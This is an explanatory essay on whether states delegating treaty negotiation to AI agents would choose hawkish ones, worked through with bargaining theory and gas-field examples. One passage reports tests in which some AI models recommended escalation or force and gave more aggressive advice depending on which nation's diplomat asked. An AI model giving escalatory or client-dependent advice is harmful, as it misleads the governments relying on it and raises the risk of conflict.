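# Would States That Delegate Negotiation to AI Agents Choose Hawkish Ones?

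## Bargaining through an agent, and what makes an agent hawkish

Strategic delegation is the practice of bargaining through a representative whose goals differ from one's own, to change how the other side behaves. A firm may send a buyer with a reputation for walking out, and a government may send a negotiator who likes the proposed treaty less than the cabinet does. Economists developed the idea for human representatives, but it applies just as well to AI systems, and arguably better, because a government can write down a program's goals but mostly has to accept an ambassador's temperament. No state has publicly given an AI system authority to conclude an agreement with another state, so the question is whether states that did so would have an incentive to choose agents tougher than themselves.

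In a simple example, states A and B share a gas field that lies under their border. If they agree on how to run it, they have a gain worth 100 to divide. If the talks fail, nobody drills and each gets 0. A side's disagreement outcome is what it gets when talks fail.

Now suppose that A could make 30 by drilling from its own side of the border, and that B could make 20 the same way. Neither has a reason to accept less than that from a joint deal, so these amounts are their limits. A party's limit, which economists call its reservation value, is the worst deal it will accept. Any division that gives A more than 30 and less than 80 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and that range is the bargaining zone. The zone can be empty. If A could make 60 alone and B 50, their limits would add up to 110, which is more than the 100 there is to divide. Even the best negotiators would then be right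 to leave without a deal, because any division would leave at least one side worse off than drilling alone.

When a state bargains for itself, its limit normally equals its disagreement outcome, but the two are different things. The disagreement outcome depends on the gas field and the drilling equipment, and the limit is the least the negotiator will accept. A state that can make 30 alone has no good reason to refuse 35 when it negotiates in person, but it can send an agent with orders to refuse 35. Strategic delegation is the study of this gap between the agent's limit and the state's disagreement outcome.

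The state that sends a negotiator is the principal, and the negotiator, human or machine, is the agent. The agent's mandate is the set of goals, limits and authority that the principal gives it. For example, the principal might tell the agent to get as large a share as possible, accept nothing under 40, and refer the text back before anyone signs. The term "agent" fits current AI systems quite well. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems that pursue a goal within boundaries, both set by a person, but plan their own steps and draw on other tools. Foreign ministries have always given envoys roughly this kind of discretion.

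The example is much simpler than real talks, which cover many issues at once and involve states whose ministries and parties have different limits. Dividing a single number is still the right place to begin, because it isolates the part of a negotiation where one side's gain is the other's loss, which is where toughness could help.

### What governments use AI for now

In late 2026 governments use AI mainly to prepare for talks and to write things up. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists that a negotiator can load data into a neural network, ask what a diplomatic or other agreement would look like, and then ask how to make the text reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the output and that the human role is crucial.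 The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported his remarks in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* ("AI helps prepare for international negotiations, Dmitriev says", 2026).

The American use is larger and more routine. The State Department's chat tool has reached 62,000 employees, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by TMF, the US government fund that helped pay for the tool. Staff use it for research and drafting, which matters in a department that produced an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023. In July 2026 the department published a playbook for other federal agencies based on its experience with the tool (Smith 2026, *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*).

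Some tools assist more directly with bargaining. A Pentagon-funded laboratory at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's stance in the war in Ukraine. The model looks for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire, according to Michigan Public's 2025 radio report *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* ADST's *Negot[AI]tor* is a bot, still in testing, that helps users anticipate responses. It draws on published State Department records and on the oral histories that ADST, an American association, collects from diplomats.

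Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, goes further and proposes a "virtual twin" of the foreign counterpart for diplomats to practise with, or two AI agents that negotiate with each other through thousands of scenarios before the real talks. Slunkin, a former diplomat, nonetheless expects negotiation to remain the hardest diplomatic function to hand over entirely and people to stay in the decision loop for the next five years. Similarly, Pérez-Hernández, a serving diplomat, would have AI agents do the monitoring, first drafts and rehearsals, and leave humans to judge when to push and when to concede (*Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*).

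That last judgment is the one a hawkish agent would make differently from its principal, so current public practice doesn't test the question directly. The public record probably understates what governments do, because a foreign ministry that let software exchange real offers with a rival would have little reason to announce it.

### Three degrees of authority

MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* lists four roles for AI: negotiating for someone, coaching them, supporting their team, and mediating between the parties. Coaching and team support are forms of advice, and a mediator works for neither side. Only an AI that negotiates for someone is an agent in the sense used here, and even it may not have the authority to accept a final deal.

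An adviser never deals with the other side. It may recommend a demand of 70, but a human decides whether to make it, so the adviser's toughness affects the other side only to the extent that it persuades that human. Dmitriev and the State Department describe AI only in this advisory role.

An agent that negotiates subject to approval exchanges offers with the other side and brings back a draft that the principal can accept or reject. Michigan Public reported a similar idea from Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. He told radio reporters that AIs might eventually open a negotiation by themselves and leave humans to "hash out the final pieces".

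An agent with authority to conclude can bind its principal. When it accepts, the state owes performance.

Treaty law already lets a state give a human envoy the power to negotiate without the power to commit. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines "full powers" as a document in which a state designates "a person or persons" to represent it. The definition lists negotiating, adopting or authenticating a text separately from expressing the state's consent to be bound. Ratification, the later act by which a state establishes that consent internationally, gives the state another chance to refuse.

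On the plain wording, a program cannot hold full powers because it is not a person. But a government could order an official who does hold them to sign whatever the program agrees to. The official's signature would then satisfy the law, even though the program made the decision. The practical question is therefore whether some human is able and willing to refuse the draft.

A government that relies on a minister's signature for safety is protected against a soft agent, but hardly at all against a hawkish one. Suppose the state could make 30 alone. If its agent agrees to 25, the state can reject the draft and lose only time. But if the agent turns down 45, the state has no draft to review. Final approval therefore can't catch an agent that was too tough unless the agent reports the offers it declined.

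### Where in the zone the deal falls

The bargaining zone says which deals are possible and leaves open which one the parties reach. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer that most of the later theory uses. Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He wrote down some conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet: it leaves no gain unused, it treats two identically placed parties identically, it does not depend on the units in which anyone measures satisfaction, and it does not change when someone strikes out options that the parties would not have chosen anyway. He then proved that only one rule meets all of them. The parties settle on the deal that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible, where each counts its gain from its own disagreement outcome. In symbols, they choose A's share $x$ to solve

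$$\max_{x}\;\bigl(u_A(x)-d_A\bigr)\,\bigl(u_B(100-x)-d_B\bigr)$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are utilities, which measure how much each negotiator values a given share, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their utilities if they reach no deal.

When both negotiators value every unit equally, the rule divides the bargaining zone in half. If the two sides would make 30 and 20 by drilling alone, the zone is 50 wide, so each side gets 25 more than it would alone and the split is 55 to 45. The product of the gains is then 25 × 25 = 625. A 60 to 40 split would lower it to 30 × 20 = 600.

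An agent's attitude to risk also affects the bargain. In the simplest case, where failure leaves both sides with 0, suppose the agents have utilities $x^a$ and $(100-x)^b$, with exponents no greater than 1. An agent with an exponent of 1 is indifferent to risk, so it values a sure 50 exactly as much as a coin flip between 100 and nothing. An agent with an exponent of 0.5 values a sure 25 as much as that coin flip, because the square root of 25 is 5 and half the square root of 100 is also 5. In a negotiation, this second agent fears a breakdown because it hates to lose what is already on offer.

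To find the deal that Nash's rule picks, imagine moving a sliver of the gain from B to A. The product rises as long as A's utility grows by a larger percentage than B's shrinks. Per unit moved, A's utility grows in the proportion $a/x$ and B's falls in the proportion $b/(100-x)$. The product peaks where the two are equal, at

$$x=\frac{100a}{a+b}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, A's agent gets 67 and B's gets 33. The split depends only on the ratio of the exponents, so equal exponents give 50 to 50 whether both agents are bold or both are timid.

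In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen gave an argument that explains why the more cautious agent gets less. Say A's agent holds out for 67 and B's agent for an even split. If A's agent gives in, it drops from 67 to 50, and it would accept up to a 25 percent risk of breakdown to avoid that. If B's agent gives in, it drops from 50 to 33. Because B's agent values its share by the square root, this counts as a smaller loss, and it would accept a risk of only about 18 percent to avoid it. Zeuthen assumed that the agent who can bear less risk, here B's, concedes next. The economist John Harsanyi later showed that repeated concessions of this kind end at Nash's solution.

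The formula uses the utilities of whoever is negotiating. Suppose B's government and its agent both have an exponent of 0.5. If the government replaces that agent with one whose exponent is 1, the split moves from 67–33 to 50–50, and B gains 17 units even though the gas field is unchanged.

One should be careful with that number because Nash's rule assumes that each side knows the other's utilities and that the parties always reach a deal if one exists. An agent's indifference to breakdown can badly hurt its principal in real negotiations, but not in the model, where nobody ever walks out.

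### Five things "hawkish" can mean

People call a negotiator hawkish for at least five reasons. These are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same person, but a principal writing a mandate can set each one separately.

The most literal form of hawkishness is a higher limit. A's government would accept anything above 30, but its agent refuses anything under 45. Such an agent may readily accept any deal above 45. If the other side believes in the limit, the split shifts towards A, by an amount calculated in the next section. But the higher limit also shrinks the bargaining zone by ruling out deals between 30 and 45, and a limit above 80 would eliminate the zone entirely.

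An agent can also have an ordinary limit but be more willing to risk breakdown in the hope of getting more, as the agent with the exponent of 1 is. There is no figure at which it stops talking, and it will take 5 if that is truly all it can get.

A binding commitment to a demand is different from a high limit. A limit is the least an agent will accept, and the agent can still bargain for more. If A's agent has a limit of 70 and B needs 20, ten units are left to bargain over, and under Nash's rule A's agent ends up with 75. An agent committed to a demand of 70 either gets 70 or leaves. It cannot accept 60, even if it would prefer 60 to nothing, because its principal has removed that option. A commitment can also be rigid without being greedy. If A could make 30 alone and B could make 20, a program that accepts only an equal split would bring A 50, while ordinary bargaining would bring A 55.

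An agent can also be hawkish in manner, using insults, ultimatums, absurd opening bids and a show of leaving. Manner need not match an agent's willingness to concede. A polite agent with a fixed limit can decline an offer of 44 nine times, while a rude one can call 20 an outrage and accept 21 an hour later. Manner is also the easiest property of an AI system to change, since one line of instructions will alter a model's tone. A later section covers experiments on whether changing the tone also changes the deals.

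Finally, greater skill does not in itself make an agent hawkish. A skilled agent works out the other side's limit, times its concessions well and spots trades that others miss, and it can do all this with exactly the same goals as its principal. Skill often produces more agreement. Slunkin imagines a system advising that referring to an old treaty, jointly developing an oil field and compromising on prisoners would together raise the chance of a deal by 34 percent. The figure is invented, but this kind of help is realistic.

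In strategic delegation, an agent is hawkish if it is less willing to settle than its principal would be. It may hold out for a higher minimum, fear breakdown less, or be committed to a demand. A tough manner or skill at bargaining does not make an agent hawkish. An agent that refuses anything under 30 faithfully represents a government that could get 30 without a deal, but the same agent is hawkish if its government could get only 10.

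Reporting on AI and foreign policy also uses "hawkish" for models that recommend force. Researchers at CSIS put tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and crisis escalation to eight models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude chose force in fewer than 17 percent of scenarios, while models from Meta, Alibaba and Google favoured escalation up to 45 percent of the time, Michigan Public reported. Several generations have since replaced these models, which date from early 2025. A model's advice to a government about using force is weak evidence of whether it would turn down 35 in talks over a gas field. The models tended to recommend more aggressive policies to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat than to a Russian or Chinese one, and this finding may be more durable. If bargaining behaviour also depends on the client, two governments could give one model identical instructions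 and get agents of different toughness.

The result of a single negotiation does not reveal which property of an agent produced it. Suppose A's agent gets 67 out of 100 in talks where failure would have left both states with nothing. The agent could have less fear of breakdown, a limit of 33.3, a commitment to demand 67, or superior skill, which economists often represent by giving one side's gain extra weight in Nash's product. These explanations imply different results when the same agents bargain again over a smaller gain.

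| A's agent differs from B's in | A's share of 100 | A's share of 60 | A's share of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit of 33.3 (B's is 0) | 67 | 47 | no deal |
| Less fear of breakdown (exponent 1 against 0.5) | 67 | 40 | 20 |
| A commitment to demand 67 | 67 | no deal | no deal |
| Greater skill (double weight) | 67 | 40 | 20 |
| An aggressive manner and nothing else | 50 | 30 | 15 |

All the agents in the table are indifferent to risk, except the B agent with the exponent of 0.5. The last row assumes that B's agent ignores the shouting. The committed agent demands a fixed amount. If it instead demanded two thirds of whatever is available, the results would be 67, 40 and 20, and could not be told apart from the effects of fearlessness or skill.

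Those two stay indistinguishable in the table however small the gain becomes. A principal can tell them apart by offering its agent, with no opponent present, a choice between a sure 40 and a coin flip for 100 or nothing. The agent with the exponent of 1 takes the coin flip and the agent with the exponent of 0.5 takes the 40, and bargaining skill doesn't affect the choice. A government could repeat such a test thousands of times on an AI agent before the talks, which it could never do with an ambassador. However, an agent's answers to hypothetical gambles may not predict what it does with a real offer.

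## Why a state might gain from a hawkish agent

A negotiator who is free to make concessions is easier to push into making them. Schelling (1956) built a theory on this observation in *An Essay on Bargaining*, and most later work on strategic delegation goes back to it. He writes that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining, meaning that a negotiator can gain from having fewer options. In his example, a man hopes to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so she won't believe him if he says he won't go above $16,000. Schelling suggests that the buyer make the claim true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gets a better price because he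 can no longer afford to offer more.

An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. In another version of the story, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot lawfully meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has no reason to argue with the agent, who has no power to agree to a higher price.

Schelling also describes agents who are tough because of their own incentives. A driver who threatens to sue over a car accident may well be bluffing, since one lawsuit is hardly worth the trouble. An insurance company's threat is more believable because the company has to settle thousands of later accidents and needs a reputation for carrying out its threats. A government could use either method with an AI agent, by writing a limit into the agent's instructions or by picking a system whose goals already make it reluctant to settle.

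### The argument and its premises

The case for a hawkish agent rests on four premises:

1. The other side sees the agent's mandate, and believes it, before it bargains.
2. Nobody can change the mandate while the talks last.
3. The agent follows the mandate, even when that means refusing a deal its principal would have liked.
4. A bargaining zone remains, so the other side can still do better by meeting the agent's terms than by having no deal.

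If all four hold, the other side's best choice is to settle for less than it would have got from the principal in person.

The first premise matters because toughness that nobody sees has no effect on what the other side offers. A secret order to refuse anything under 45 costs A the deals just below that figure and gets it nothing in return. (Secrecy can help in other ways. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* has a model in which the side that receives a final offer gains by delegating to an agent whose decision rule is opaque.)

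Schelling's example shows how the second premise can fail. The seller can visit the third party who holds the bet, offer him a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so he should take the money. The bet has then only moved the negotiation to a different person. Similarly, a mandate protects a government only if the people who could change it are hard to reach or have no interest in changing it.

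The third premise is a problem with human agents, who have interests of their own. Schelling notes that some agents' rewards depend more on whether they reach a deal than on how good it is, and such an agent will tend to be softer than the principal wants. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, Cai and Cont study a seller who hires an intermediary and cannot fully observe the intermediary's effort or knowledge. The seller can still gain a good deal of commitment by setting a minimum price, but usually not full commitment. A program has no salary to protect, but it may still not hold reliably to a limit. A later section looks at experiments that test this.

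The fourth premise depends on what the other state could get without a deal. An agent that insists on 45 out of 100 leaves the other state 55. A state that could get only 20 on its own may accept that, but one that could get 60 would refuse.

The argument also assumes that the other side won't refuse a profitable deal out of spite. Schelling's seller takes the $16,000 unless he is angry enough to withhold the house. Governments answer to publics that may prefer no deal to a humiliating one, so a government that expects trouble at home has a higher limit than its drilling revenue would suggest.

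### What a higher limit is worth

When both agents value every unit equally, Nash's rule gives each side its limit plus half of the remainder. If the limits are $r_A$ and $r_B$ and there is 100 to share, A receives

$$r_A+\frac{100-r_A-r_B}{2}=\frac{100+r_A-r_B}{2}$$

In the gas-field example, faithful agents with limits of 30 and 20 left A with 55. If A's agent instead refuses anything under 45, A gets (100 + 45 − 20)/2 = 62.5. Raising the limit by 15 raises A's share by 7.5, and in general each unit added to A's limit adds half a unit to its share. The gain is only half because the extra unit set aside for A comes out of the remainder, and A would have received half of it there.

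Each increase of a given size in A's limit is worth the same to A, as long as the two limits add up to no more than 100. With B's limit at 20, A does best with a limit of 80, which gives it the entire gain from cooperation and leaves B where it would be without a deal. In practice, A would leave B a little extra so that B has a reason to sign. But if A sets its limit at 81, no deal is possible, and A's payoff drops from 80 to the 30 it can make by itself.

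B can reason in the same way. If both sides keep raising their limits for as long as they gain from it, they stop when $r_A+r_B=100$. Any pair of limits that adds up to 100 and leaves each side at least as well off as drilling alone is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own limit. If A's limit is 70 and B's is 30, for example, they split 70–30. A would lose half a unit for each unit it lowered its limit, and it would lose the deal if it raised its limit. Limits of 40 and 60 are just as stable. Both sides therefore have a reason to be tough, but the theory doesn't determine the final split.

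The same formula appears in a model that Nash published in 1953, in which two players each demand a share and get what they asked for if the demands are compatible. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, point out that this game has many equilibria, including a bad one in which each player demands everything and they go to war. Something similar can happen over the gas field if both agents refuse anything under 100. There is then no deal, and A gets 30 and B gets 20. A cannot fix this alone, because the only deal B's agent would accept gives A nothing, which is worse for A than drilling.

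### When both sides can send a hawk

In the simplest case, both governments get 0 if negotiations fail. If each must send either a hawk or a faithful agent with a limit of 0, the results depend heavily on how tough the hawk is.

| Who sends a hawk | Split if a hawk's limit is 40 | Split if a hawk's limit is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Only A | 70–30 | 80–20 |
| Only B | 30–70 | 20–80 |
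| Both | 50–50 | 0–0 |

With a limit of 40, the hawk is the better choice whatever the other side does. It gets 70 instead of 50 against a faithful agent, and 50 instead of 30 against another hawk. So both governments send hawks and end up with 50–50, the same split they would have had with faithful agents. But they have much less room for error, because the zone is now 20 wide instead of 100. If the field turns out to hold 75 units of gain, two faithful agents would share it equally, while two hawks would fail to reach a deal.

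With a limit of 60, a government's best choice depends on which agent it expects the other side to send. If it expects a faithful agent, it should send a hawk and take 80. It should send a faithful agent and accept 20 if it expects a hawk, since two hawks get nothing. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve, and crash if neither does.

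Chicken has two equilibria in which one side sends a hawk and the other yields, and a third in which both sides are unpredictable. To find the third, let $p$ be the chance that the other side sends a hawk. A hawk then earns 80 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise nothing, while a faithful agent earns 50 with probability $1-p$ and 20 with probability $p$. A government is willing to do either only if the two are worth the same:

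$$80(1-p)=50(1-p)+20p$$

The solution is $p=0.6$. Two hawks meet with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the agreement rate is 64 percent, and each side can expect 32, compared with 50 if neither could send a hawk. Governments don't choose their agents at random, so the 60 percent is more sensibly read as a belief. If each government thinks there is a 60 percent chance of facing a hawk, neither has a clear reason to prefer one option.

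In this equilibrium, governments use a more extreme agent more often, even though a clash is so wasteful. For any hawk with a limit $h$ above 50, the same calculation gives a probability of $h/100$ that each side sends it. If the only hawk available refuses anything under 90, a side that yields to it gets only 5 and so loses little by risking a clash instead. Each side therefore sends the hawk 90 percent of the time, the agreement rate falls to 19 percent and each side expects 9.5.

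### Agents that are less afraid of breakdown

A government can also make its agent hawkish by choosing one that is more willing to risk a breakdown in talks, without giving it a higher limit. In theory this is much safer, but partly because the theory leaves some things out.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied parties who can misreport their attitude to risk before Nash's rule divides the gain. A cautious government that sends a bold agent raises the same problem because it is bargaining with someone else's preferences, though the paper does not discuss agents. When there is only one good to divide, each party does best to appear indifferent to risk, whatever the other does, and they split the good equally.

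Under the formula from the previous section, $100a/(a+b)$, A's share rises with its own agent's exponent $a$ whatever B's exponent is, so each side picks the largest exponent available, which is 1, or indifference to risk. This helps the more cautious government, which moves from a third of the gain to half in the earlier example. If the two governments are equally cautious, delegation does not change their shares, because they would have split the gain equally without it.

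The result depends on capping the exponents at 1, which rules out agents that like risk. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003) removes the cap. In its model, if the two reported preferences are incompatible under Nash's rule, a coin toss decides which side gets everything. In the worked example, the cautious side again gets a third if both sides are truthful. Once the parties can claim to like risk, the cautious side can get anywhere from 25 to 50 percent. It would never settle for less than 25 percent, because the coin toss is worth that much to it. Gómez also finds that a party who can credibly commit first can choose the split, an advantage that doesn't exist with the cap in place. The coin toss is a mild punishment for incompatible claims. If such claims left both sides with nothing, the same reasoning would support almost any division, as it does when governments choose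 limits.

Before Gómez, the economist Dallas Burtraw allowed a broader class of preferences in 1992 than Crawford and Varian had, and got several equilibria instead of one, according to Segendorff (1998), *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*. Burtraw (1993), in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, then studied principals who communicate their instructions imperfectly. Using numerical methods, he found a single equilibrium in which the agents sometimes fail to agree and the dispute goes to a backup procedure such as arbitration. As the noise shrinks towards zero, this equilibrium approaches one of the equilibria from 1992. A little imprecision in the instructions can therefore determine which split the parties reach, but it also causes some talks to fail.

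### Why both sides can lose from delegation

When two states negotiate over a single good, every deal divides the whole gain, so a bad choice of agents can hurt both states only by preventing a deal. But most treaties cover several issues, so the agents can reach a deal that suits their own preferences but that both states like less than the one they would have made themselves.

*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) models two parties who choose their negotiators at the same time, before the negotiators bargain over two goods. The main case has one equilibrium, in which both parties send someone different from themselves unless the two parties have identical tastes. Compared with negotiating in person, one party may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose, and they never both gain. *Bilateral delegation in wage and employment bargaining in monopoly* (Chatterjee and Saha,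 2013) similarly finds that when both sides delegate pay talks, the amount they have to share shrinks severely and they cannot both gain.

Segendorff's model is closer to diplomacy. Two nations each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both nations, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each person has a number between 0 and 1 for how much they care about the private good, and people with higher numbers want to spend less on emissions cuts. Each government picks one citizen, with any number it likes, to bargain for it.

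Segendorff compares two degrees of authority. In the first version the agents only negotiate, and if they fail, each government decides by itself how much to spend on emissions. In the second version the agents take that decision too. When both governments have a taste for the private good of 0.2, he gets these results:

| Arrangement | Each agent's taste for the private good | Share of resources spent on the public good | Each government's satisfaction |
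|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | no agents | 80% | 1.278 |
| Governments negotiate in person | no agents | 90% | 1.340 |
| Agents negotiate, governments decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Agents negotiate and also decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 75% | 1.223 |

In both versions, the governments choose agents who care less about emissions than they do. When the agents have less authority, the governments gain about a fifth less than they would have by negotiating themselves. When the agents have more authority, both governments end up worse off than if there had been no talks.

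The difference comes from what each agent would do if the talks failed. An agent who cares little about emissions would cut them very little, which makes failure worse for the other nation's agent, who therefore concedes more. This threat outweighs these agents' greater caution about risk, which would normally weaken them under Nash's rule. Each government wants to make the threat whatever the other does, and Segendorff compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

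He acknowledges that the results depend on the utility function he chose, so readers shouldn't take the figures literally. But the distinction also applies to AI agents. A government that lets a program negotiate over the gas field while ministers keep control of the drilling is in the milder version. If the government also lets the program decide how fast to drill after talks fail, it is in the dangerous version, and it may have given the program that power precisely because doing so improves the government's bargaining position.

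All these losses come from simple mandates that give the agent a fixed taste or a fixed limit, not from delegation itself. Segendorff cites a 1991 paper by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai in which principals can write a much wider range of contracts that the other side can see. With the right contracts, any cooperative outcome of the original bargaining game can become the only equilibrium.

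### Committing first

In the version of Chicken above, government A gains by appointing its hawk before government B chooses an agent. Once B sees that A's agent has a fixed limit of 60, B can send a faithful agent and get 20 or send a hawk and get nothing. B therefore sends a faithful agent, and A gets 80 instead of the 32 it could expect if neither government could predict the other's choice.

If A can choose any limit, being first is worth even more, because A can set its limit just under 100 and B's best reply is to ask for the little that is left. The standard model of crisis bargaining has the same logic, except that the alternative to a deal is war. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) describes how a state that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and knows its opponent's costs, asks for the largest share the opponent will accept.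 If each side has an even chance of winning and war would cost the opponent the equivalent of 20, the state demands 70 and leaves 30, which is what the opponent could expect from fighting. The result changes when the state can go back on its ultimatum and keep talking, which the next section covers.

Committing first helps only if the other side finds out before it commits too. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make a firm offer face to face wins. But if people bargain by letter, an offer binds the writer as soon as they sign it, and there is no sale if the other party has already signed an incompatible one.

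Schelling concludes from this that the advantage may go to the party who cannot receive messages, provided that the other party knows it. Committing first will not deter such a party, so the other side can avoid a stalemate only by holding back. A government could put itself in this position by announcing an AI agent that ignores the other side's declarations and that ministers cannot recall, though the result would be terrible if both governments did so.

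Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which the danger of a clash often fails to make either side cautious. Two states start from an agreed division, and each can give up something of value to try to commit itself to a larger demand. An attempt may fail. If only one state succeeds, the other must concede or go to war. If both succeed, there is war.

Suppose the starting division is 50–50, an attempt to commit succeeds half the time, and war is worth 20 to each side after its costs. A state that commits alone can demand 80, since the other would rather take 20 than fight for the same amount. If the other side makes no attempt, trying to commit raises a state's expected payoff from 50 to 65. If the other side does try, trying as well raises it from 35 to 42.5. So when an attempt costs less than 7.5, both states try, and there is a 25 percent chance of a war that neither wanted. If an attempt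 costs between 7.5 and 15, the game is Chicken again, and it may be that only one side tries. Above 15, neither does.

Caution doesn't help here because the winner demands so much. A state that holds back while its rival commits successfully gets 20, the same as in a clash, so it loses nothing by trying to commit too. If each side's cost of committing is private, making war more destructive can also make it more likely, because an uncommitted state will concede more to avoid fighting, which increases the gain from committing. Both states would prefer a rule against such attempts, but Baliga and Sjöström, following Schelling, assume that they cannot agree on one beforehand because the attempts are themselves part of the bargaining.

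AI could matter by making it easier for a government to try to commit itself to a position. In the past, a government had to stake its prestige or move troops to do this. If it could instead publish a program with a fixed limit, and others believed that the program was really in charge, attempts would be easy and the model's low-cost case would apply. But others might well doubt that the program was in charge, since announcements that are easy to make are also easy to disbelieve.

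Failed commitments need not lead to a final breakdown. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2024) models negotiations in which a party can back down, at a loss to itself. The parties either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and settle after a delay, when someone concedes. For two states with an idle gas field, a year of deadlock would still be a loss, though a smaller one than never reaching a deal.

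### How tough the agent should be

Real governments can usually choose something between a faithful agent and an extreme one. If hawks with limits of 40 and 60 are both available, and failure again leaves both sides with 0, A's payoffs are as follows:

| A's limit | B's limit is 0 | B's limit is 40 | B's limit is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 |

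A limit of 40 beats a limit of 0 in every column, so neither government should send a faithful agent. Raising the limit from 40 to 60 gains A 10 if B's limit is 40 but loses A 40 if B's limit is also 60, so A should do it only if it thinks the chance that B chose 60 is below 20 percent. Having a moderate hawk available, with a limit of 40, removes most of the damage. In the equilibrium where both sides are unpredictable, each now sends the tougher hawk 20 percent of the time, the agreement rate is 96 percent and each side expects 48. When the only options were 0 and 60, each sent the tougher hawk 60 percent of the time, the agreement rate was 64 percent and each side expected 32.

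A limit of 40 isn't safe against every opponent. If B's agent refuses anything under 90, a faithful agent still gets 5 and the moderate hawk gets nothing. Moderate toughness is a good choice against opponents whose own demands are reasonable, and there is little to win anyway against one whose demands are extreme.

In the limit-setting model, an agent can push to the edge of the zone without risk, but one unit more ends the talks. In Rasmusen's smoother model, every increase in toughness brings a larger share and a higher risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is a 50–50 split, because the side with the larger share loses more if the talks fail and so has less reason to be tough. Failed talks can still waste much of the gain. For example, suppose that each side's share is proportional to its toughness, and that the percentage chance of breakdown is the sum of the two toughness levels. Each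 side then chooses a level of 25, so half of all talks fail and each side gets only a quarter of the gain on average.

The strategic-delegation argument therefore gives a state reason to send an agent only somewhat tougher than itself, and only when the bargaining zone is wide and the other side can see that the agent's mandate is fixed. Under those conditions, a state that alone refused to do so would be at a disadvantage. But states have no general reason to send an uncompromising agent, which helps only if the opponent will see the commitment in time and back down. A government that is wrong about either can lose the whole deal while trying for a slightly better one.

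## When the mandate is secret or can be changed

Suppose that state B makes state A a single take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to split the gas field's gain of 100, and that both get 0 if A refuses. Offers come in whole units, and neither side signs a deal that gives it nothing. If A negotiates for itself, B offers 1 and A accepts, because 1 is better than 0. But suppose A sends an agent with orders to refuse anything below 99. As long as B can see those orders and A can't change them, B will offer 99 and keep 1, because a lower offer would leave it with nothing.

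People who can commit to a minimum demand don't demand as much as they could. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros, and in one version the responder could first announce an irrevocable minimum. The proposer got 2 euros if there was no deal, so a purely selfish responder should have demanded 10. Responders committed to about half the money or slightly more, and in the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal. Reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the results best. But these people were bargaining for themselves, and a ministry setting an AI agent's minimum may show less restraint.

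### When the other side can't see the mandate

Now suppose that B knows A has sent an agent but doesn't know the agent's limit. If A secretly lowers the limit from 99 to 1, B still makes the same offer, because the offer depends only on what B expects the limit to be.

Many different expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose A has ordered its agent to refuse anything below 60, and B expects this and offers 60. B would lose the deal by offering 59. A can't gain by changing the order, since A would still get 60 with a lower limit, and a higher one would end the talks. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium, and the same is true with 20 or 99 in place of 60.

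But A has no good reason to give such an order in secret. If B offers 60 or more, A gets the same amount with a hidden limit of 60 as with a hidden limit of 1. If B offers 40, A gets 40 with the limit of 1 and nothing with the limit of 60. The higher limit is never better for A and is sometimes worse, so game theorists call it weakly dominated. If B assumes that A avoids such orders, B offers 1, and A does no better than if it had negotiated in person.

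This objection requires perfect secrecy. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that B sees the agent's real orders, and knows they are real, before making its offer. If B otherwise offers 60, a limit of 60 always brings A 60. A limit of 1 brings A only 59.41 on average, because one time in a hundred B sees the limit and offers 1, so A has a reason to give the tough order. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, show for a similar game that hidden toughness passes the test if there is any chance that the other side sees the contract.

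A higher chance of a leak also raises A's minimum share in any equilibrium where neither side randomises. If B learns the mandate with probability $q$, A can set a limit of 99 and get $99q$ on average. B's offer when it doesn't know the mandate must be at least that high, or A would do better by setting the limit at 99. With an even chance of a leak, A gets at least 50.

### What economists have proved about hidden mandates

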